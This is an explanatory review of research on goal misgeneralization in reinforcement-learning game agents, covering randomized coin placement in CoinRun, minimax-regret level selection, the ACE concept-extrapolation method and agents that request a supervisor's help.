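Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time, then tested them on levels with randomly placed coins. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi pointed out that 2% was enough to cut goal misgeneralization to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later describes 2% as preventing the failure, which overstates a roughly threefold reduction.

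Placing the coin at random in 2% of training attempts changed much of what the agents did, even though an agent that ignored coins would lose less than 1% of the available reward. In a run of about 1.6 million attempts, the agent meets roughly 32,000 random coins. It would hit many of them by accident, since even a script that only moves right gets 55.5% of random coins.

Agents trained on more levels with randomly placed coins also died or got stuck more often, even on levels like those in training, so unfamiliar coin positions can't be the cause. adamShimi guesses that agents learn to attempt something harder before they are competent at it. This is plausible if all the agents trained for the standard 200 million steps, because those with random coins had more to learn in the same number of steps.

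Lost practice could also contribute, since an agent that reaches a coin halfway through a level never meets the obstacles beyond it. But even when the coin is placed randomly in 11% of levels, this would remove only about 5% of the agent's practice. Longer training would show whether the agents trained with more random coins catch up in skill.

To use this remedy, designers must know to vary the coin's position. They also need a reward that stays correct when the coin moves, which the game's code provides.

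### How far the object has to move

Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels with random coins. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agents earned almost the same reward in levels with displaced coins whether or not the coin was visible. When the training coin could be anywhere in the last 20% of the level, the agents learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

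Shah and colleagues chose coin positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so a range of 20% seems to mean three positions, at 80, 90 and 100%. If so, the coin was short of the end in about two thirds of their training levels. Koch and colleagues rarely moved the coin, but when they did, it could be anywhere in the level. Both methods worked, so neither frequent nor large changes in position are always necessary.

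In Maze, small changes to the cheese's position during training worked less well. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in regions of different sizes around the top right corner, and the agents still tended to go to the corner unless the region was large.

The way the two games show a level may explain the difference. The CoinRun picture is centred on the agent, so a coin a little before the end of the level can look much like one in the middle. The Maze picture shows the whole maze, so cheese near the top right always appears in that part of the picture, and a network can learn to go there without learning much about cheese elsewhere. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by centring the Maze picture on the mouse.

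Longer episodes can also add variety to training. Shah and colleagues built a small grid game in which an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that attacks, so shields, like keys, are useful only as a means. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. When tested on 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the later stage without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

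For the Maze experiment in which the agent must choose between colour and shape, adamShimi suggested adding objects to the training mazes with the goal's colour but a different shape. Shape would then be the only reliable guide to the reward. But the designers would first have to notice that colour and shape always go together in training.

Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty with adding variety is that many features of the world stay the same throughout training, and designers can't easily list all of those that might later change. In their example of a scheduling assistant, one such feature is the absence of a pandemic.

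### Regret and the 1% problem

If designers can generate varied levels but don't know which ones matter, they may include too few of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses this case and proposes training on the levels where an agent has the most room for improvement. The measure is regret:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and reaching it gives a reward of 1, discounted with γ = 0.999. The best return is 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.98. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. An agent that visits the corner first and reaches the cheese at step 60 gets about 0.94, so its regret is 0.04. Regret is therefore much better for detecting an agent that ignores the cheese than one that makes a detour.

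Ordinary RL maximizes the average return over the training levels. The alternative objective, minimax expected regret, is to find the policy with the lowest average regret when a hypothetical adversary picks the mix of levels that makes that regret highest.

Here are three invented policies. The training set has 1% distinguishing levels, in which the cheese is away from the corner, and returns are simplified so that reaching the cheese always counts as 1:

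| Policy | Return, cheese in corner (99%) | Return, cheese elsewhere (1%) | Average in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese but fails 2% of the time in every level | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The policy that goes to the corner has a higher average return than the slightly clumsy one that goes to the cheese, but it has by far the highest worst-case regret of the three policies.

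Training never finds the perfect policy, so the paper analyzes what can happen when training stops within a tolerance ε of the best score. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal loses more than C on the intended goal, where returns lie between 0 and 1. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in the test.

**Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best average return in training, pursues the proxy goal optimally in the test, and has an average test return on the intended goal more than βC below the best.

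The proof constructs such a policy:

1. In every level, the policy pursues the proxy goal optimally. In distinguishing levels, it does so in a way that costs it more than C.
2. In the other training levels it loses nothing, because there any optimal policy for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one.
3. In the distinguishing training levels it can lose at most 1 each, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.
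4. In the test, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

In the table, α is 0.01, so ordinary training with a tolerance of 0.01 could stop at the policy that goes to the corner. That policy earns no reward if every test level has its cheese elsewhere.

**Theorem 2.** If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return in the test is within ε of the best.

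The adversary could have picked the test levels, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in the test. With a tolerance of 0.01, only the first policy in the table qualifies, and with 0.02 the clumsy policy also qualifies. The policy that goes to the corner is excluded at any tolerance below 1, however rare the distinguishing levels are in training.

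Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return on every possible mix of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

Theorem 1 shows only that ordinary training can end with the wrong policy. It leaves out the network's inductive biases, so it doesn't predict how often this happens. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels, an agent that ignored it would have lost less than 1% of its reward, yet training still made the agents much more likely to pursue the coin.

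Theorem 2 applies most directly to games that show the whole level. A CoinRun agent sees only part of it, so even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, for example from taking the upper path when the coin is on the lower one. The paper extends the theorem to such games, but the guarantee becomes weaker if some other mix of levels has more unavoidable regret than the test levels. An agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret in the test levels below that higher amount.

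### Replaying and editing levels

No algorithm can search all possible levels for the worst mix, so the experiments compare ordinary training with two approximations. All three methods update the policy with PPO.

- **Ordinary training**, also called domain randomization, draws new levels from a fixed distribution and trains on all of them.
- **Replay** keeps a store of 4,096 levels. Some rounds only try out new levels, estimate the agent's regret on each and keep those with the highest estimates. The other rounds train the agent on levels from the store.
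- **Editing**, with an algorithm called ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. It applies 12 small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the copies with high regret.

In the main experiments, edits never moved the cheese or changed the number of keys and chests. Editing could therefore produce more variants of distinguishing levels already found, but could not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

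The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The agents then had to cope with test levels that were nearly all distinguishing:

| Game | Share that ordinary training needed | Results with replay or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
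| Keys and Chests | About 10% | Depended heavily on how regret was estimated |

The strongest combination was editing with exact regret, which succeeded in all three games even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing levels. If each round draws one new level for each of the 256 parallel copies of the game, a run of 200 million training steps would sample only about 16 distinguishing levels. Editing can turn those few into many similar levels, while ordinary training would use each one only briefly.

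Longer training can partly replace a better choice of levels. In the dish game, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the failure after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should bring the policy closer to the best score and so reduce ε. But with a smaller share of distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training reduced the failure less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million. In the two cheese games, those methods took about 80 minutes per run and ordinary training about 40, so the extra time was modest.

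The 1% figure for the dish game depends on how the game presents the dish. The researchers gave the agent six identical grids showing the dish and one showing the cheese, to encourage it to go for the dish. With one grid for each, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding grids for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. Designers therefore can't assume that the share of distinguishing levels needed in one game will be enough in another.

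Another experiment placed the displaced cheese only in a region near the corner during training, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region. Replay and editing found more of the useful levels and sometimes produced agents that also went to cheese far from the corner.

The researchers tested one agent from each set-up on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. With the more advanced methods, agents generally got the cheese in more positions, but even some of these agents failed at certain positions, which an average over many levels can hide.

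### When the regret estimate is wrong

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in a level, which the researchers could compute in these small games. For the cheese games, they found the shortest path to the cheese. For Keys and Chests, they checked 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect three keys and open three chests, because the fastest order depends on the layout.

Larger games rarely allow this, so the researchers also tried an estimate that needs no such calculation:

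estimated regret = highest return the agent has ever had in the level − its current average return there

The estimate works if the agent sometimes does well by chance. In the cheese games, an agent that usually ignores the cheese may stumble on it once, and the level then gets a high estimate. In Keys and Chests, a high return requires opening several chests, which is unlikely to happen by accident when there are only three in the maze. Invented numbers show the result, ignoring discounting:

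| | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 3 | 3 |
| Highest return so far | 3 | 1 |
| Current average return | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| True regret | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Estimated regret | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent has far more to learn in the second level, but the algorithm gives higher priority to the first. When the agent fails to open chests, its performance doesn't show how many it could have opened.

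With this estimate, editing did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The estimate also hurt editing more than it hurt replay, apparently because editing can copy levels and so filled the store with more of the wrong ones. Editing did well when the researchers supplied the exact regret, so the problem was the estimate rather than the game or the objective. The researchers suggest training a second policy to estimate the best return, or using a critic's predictions.

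Choosing levels by low return instead of high regret avoids the need to know the best possible return, but it favors mazes in which no agent can reach the cheese. For most training distributions, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary levels, and the resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner. A regret-based method drops unsolvable mazes because their best possible return is zero, which makes their regret zero.

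### What regret-based training requires

Designers who use these methods need a way to generate distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them, but they don't have to name the proxy goal or label those levels.

When the generator produces no distinguishing levels, replay can't find any, and edits that leave the cheese in place can't create them. Editing succeeded when the researchers allowed edits to move the cheese anywhere, even though the original training levels all had cheese in the corner. The designers had to let edits change the cheese's position, but they didn't have to specify which positions mattered.

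A correct reward is easy to guarantee in a maze, where the code rewards the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Outside games, a reward function may be least reliable in the unusual situations that these methods look for. If it rewards the wrong behaviour there, concentrating training on those situations could strengthen that behaviour. The paper leaves open how to train safely when the intended goal is uncertain in rare situations.

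### One answer from a person

Armstrong and colleagues use an agent's experience in new levels without giving it any reward there. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) looks for different reward functions that all fit the training levels, then asks which one the designers meant. In CoinRun it worked as follows:

1. The agent trained with the coin at the end of each level, and the algorithm had examples of situations with and without reward.
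2. The agent explored 50 levels with random coins, moving mainly right, and stored the pictures from the first 50 steps. It received no reward.
3. ACE compared these pictures with those from training and produced two candidate reward functions. One gave a high score for reaching the right-hand end, the other for getting the coin.
4. A person could look at a typical high-scoring picture for each candidate and choose the one that showed the intended goal. This choice is one bit of information.
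5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

On 50,000 new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70%, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Another version, which received no answer and trained on the average of the two candidates, got the coin in 65.42%.

Averaging may give an agent a reason to delay getting the coin. If touching the coin ends the episode, as in the standard game, an agent that goes straight to the coin gets only half of the average reward. To get both halves, it has to reach the end first and then come back for the coin, which takes longer and exposes it to more obstacles. Armstrong and colleagues don't say whether this explains the lower figure.

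The person's answer clearly helped, but the better agent still missed 28% of the coins. Suppose a fully competent agent would get 95% of the coins if it always went for them and 59% if it ignored them. A rate of 71.70% would then mean that the ACE agent went for the coin in only about 35% of levels. These assumptions are rough, but the result falls well short of the solution promised in the paper's title. In at least one level, the agent turned back from the right-hand end to fetch a coin, which the standard agent did not do.

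Part of the gain could also come from extra practice, because the ACE agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins and the standard agent did not. Training the standard agent for another 100,000 steps on the same levels, with a reward for reaching the end, would show how much the practice contributes. The extra training is only 0.05% of the original 200 million steps, so its effect on general skill is probably small.

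ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrives at its two candidates, so other researchers can't check or repeat that step from the description. Armstrong and colleagues relate ACE to published methods that train several models to fit the same labelled data while making them disagree on new, unlabelled data. In CoinRun, the useful disagreement was between the coin and the end of the level. In a more complex setting, models could disagree in many ways, and both candidates might be wrong.

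This method requires samples of the new situations before designers rely on the agent there, but it doesn't require rewards in those situations. It also requires someone who can recognize the intended goal from a picture, which is easy when the goal is a coin but would be harder if the candidate goals differed only in their long-term effects.

Shah and colleagues discuss a more general version, in which a system keeps every function that fits its training data and defers to people when the functions disagree. They warn that requiring complete agreement may make the system ask for help too often. Weighting the functions by how plausible they seem avoids this, but the result may then depend heavily on the weights.

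### Asking a supervisor for help

Trinh and colleagues left the standard CoinRun agent unchanged and let it ask for help during the test. Whenever it asked, the expert agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins, chose its next action, standing in for a human supervisor.

To decide when the agent should ask the supervisor, Trinh and colleagues first tried five measures of its uncertainty about its next action, such as the probability of its preferred action. They set a threshold using values recorded in levels like those used in training. For example, the agent might ask whenever that probability was lower than in 80% of the recorded steps. They then compared average rewards over 1,000 levels at different rates of asking, without deducting anything for the supervisor's time.

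The agent earned higher rewards with each of the five measures than it did alone, even when it asked for help very rarely, and the measures did not differ significantly. But it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin.

This timing makes sense for an agent that has learned to move right. A coin on a ledge doesn't make it uncertain, because moving right still seems correct and its internal state may hardly represent the coin. Its uncertainty rises at the wall, where the episode would normally have ended. In CoinRun, the agent can sometimes still go back for the coin, but if mistakes were irreversible, a request at that point would be useless.

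Trinh and colleagues therefore tried to detect unfamiliar situations directly, by training an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD on observations from ordinary levels. The detector learns to map familiar observations close to a central point, so an observation that lands far from this point counts as unusual. It did barely better than the uncertainty measures when given raw pictures, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of the picture. The agent then asked for help throughout the level, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

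A much simpler rule did as well. An agent that asked at random did about as well as one using the detector and significantly better than one using its own uncertainty. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come before the agent passes the coin. Suppose it can reach a coin by jumping at any of five successive steps. If it asks 10% of the time, the chance of getting the expert's advice in at least one of those steps is

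1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

An agent that asks for help only at the wall cannot get advice in time. Without the comparison with random asking, the gain from the uncertainty measures would look like evidence that the agent could tell when it needed help.

Two helper policies learned when to call the expert by training on levels with randomly placed coins, and they did much better than all of these rules. Trinh and colleagues present them only as an upper limit, because designers usually can't train on the situations in which the agent will later need help.

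The expert had the same advantage. In this experiment, designers who could train the expert could have used it instead of the original agent. The method makes more sense with a human supervisor, who may recognize the right action in situations that nobody could simulate beforehand. The designers then don't have to anticipate how the levels will change, but someone must know what to do when they change and be available to answer in time. The agent received advice for only one step at a time and learned nothing from it, so it would need the same help again in the next level.
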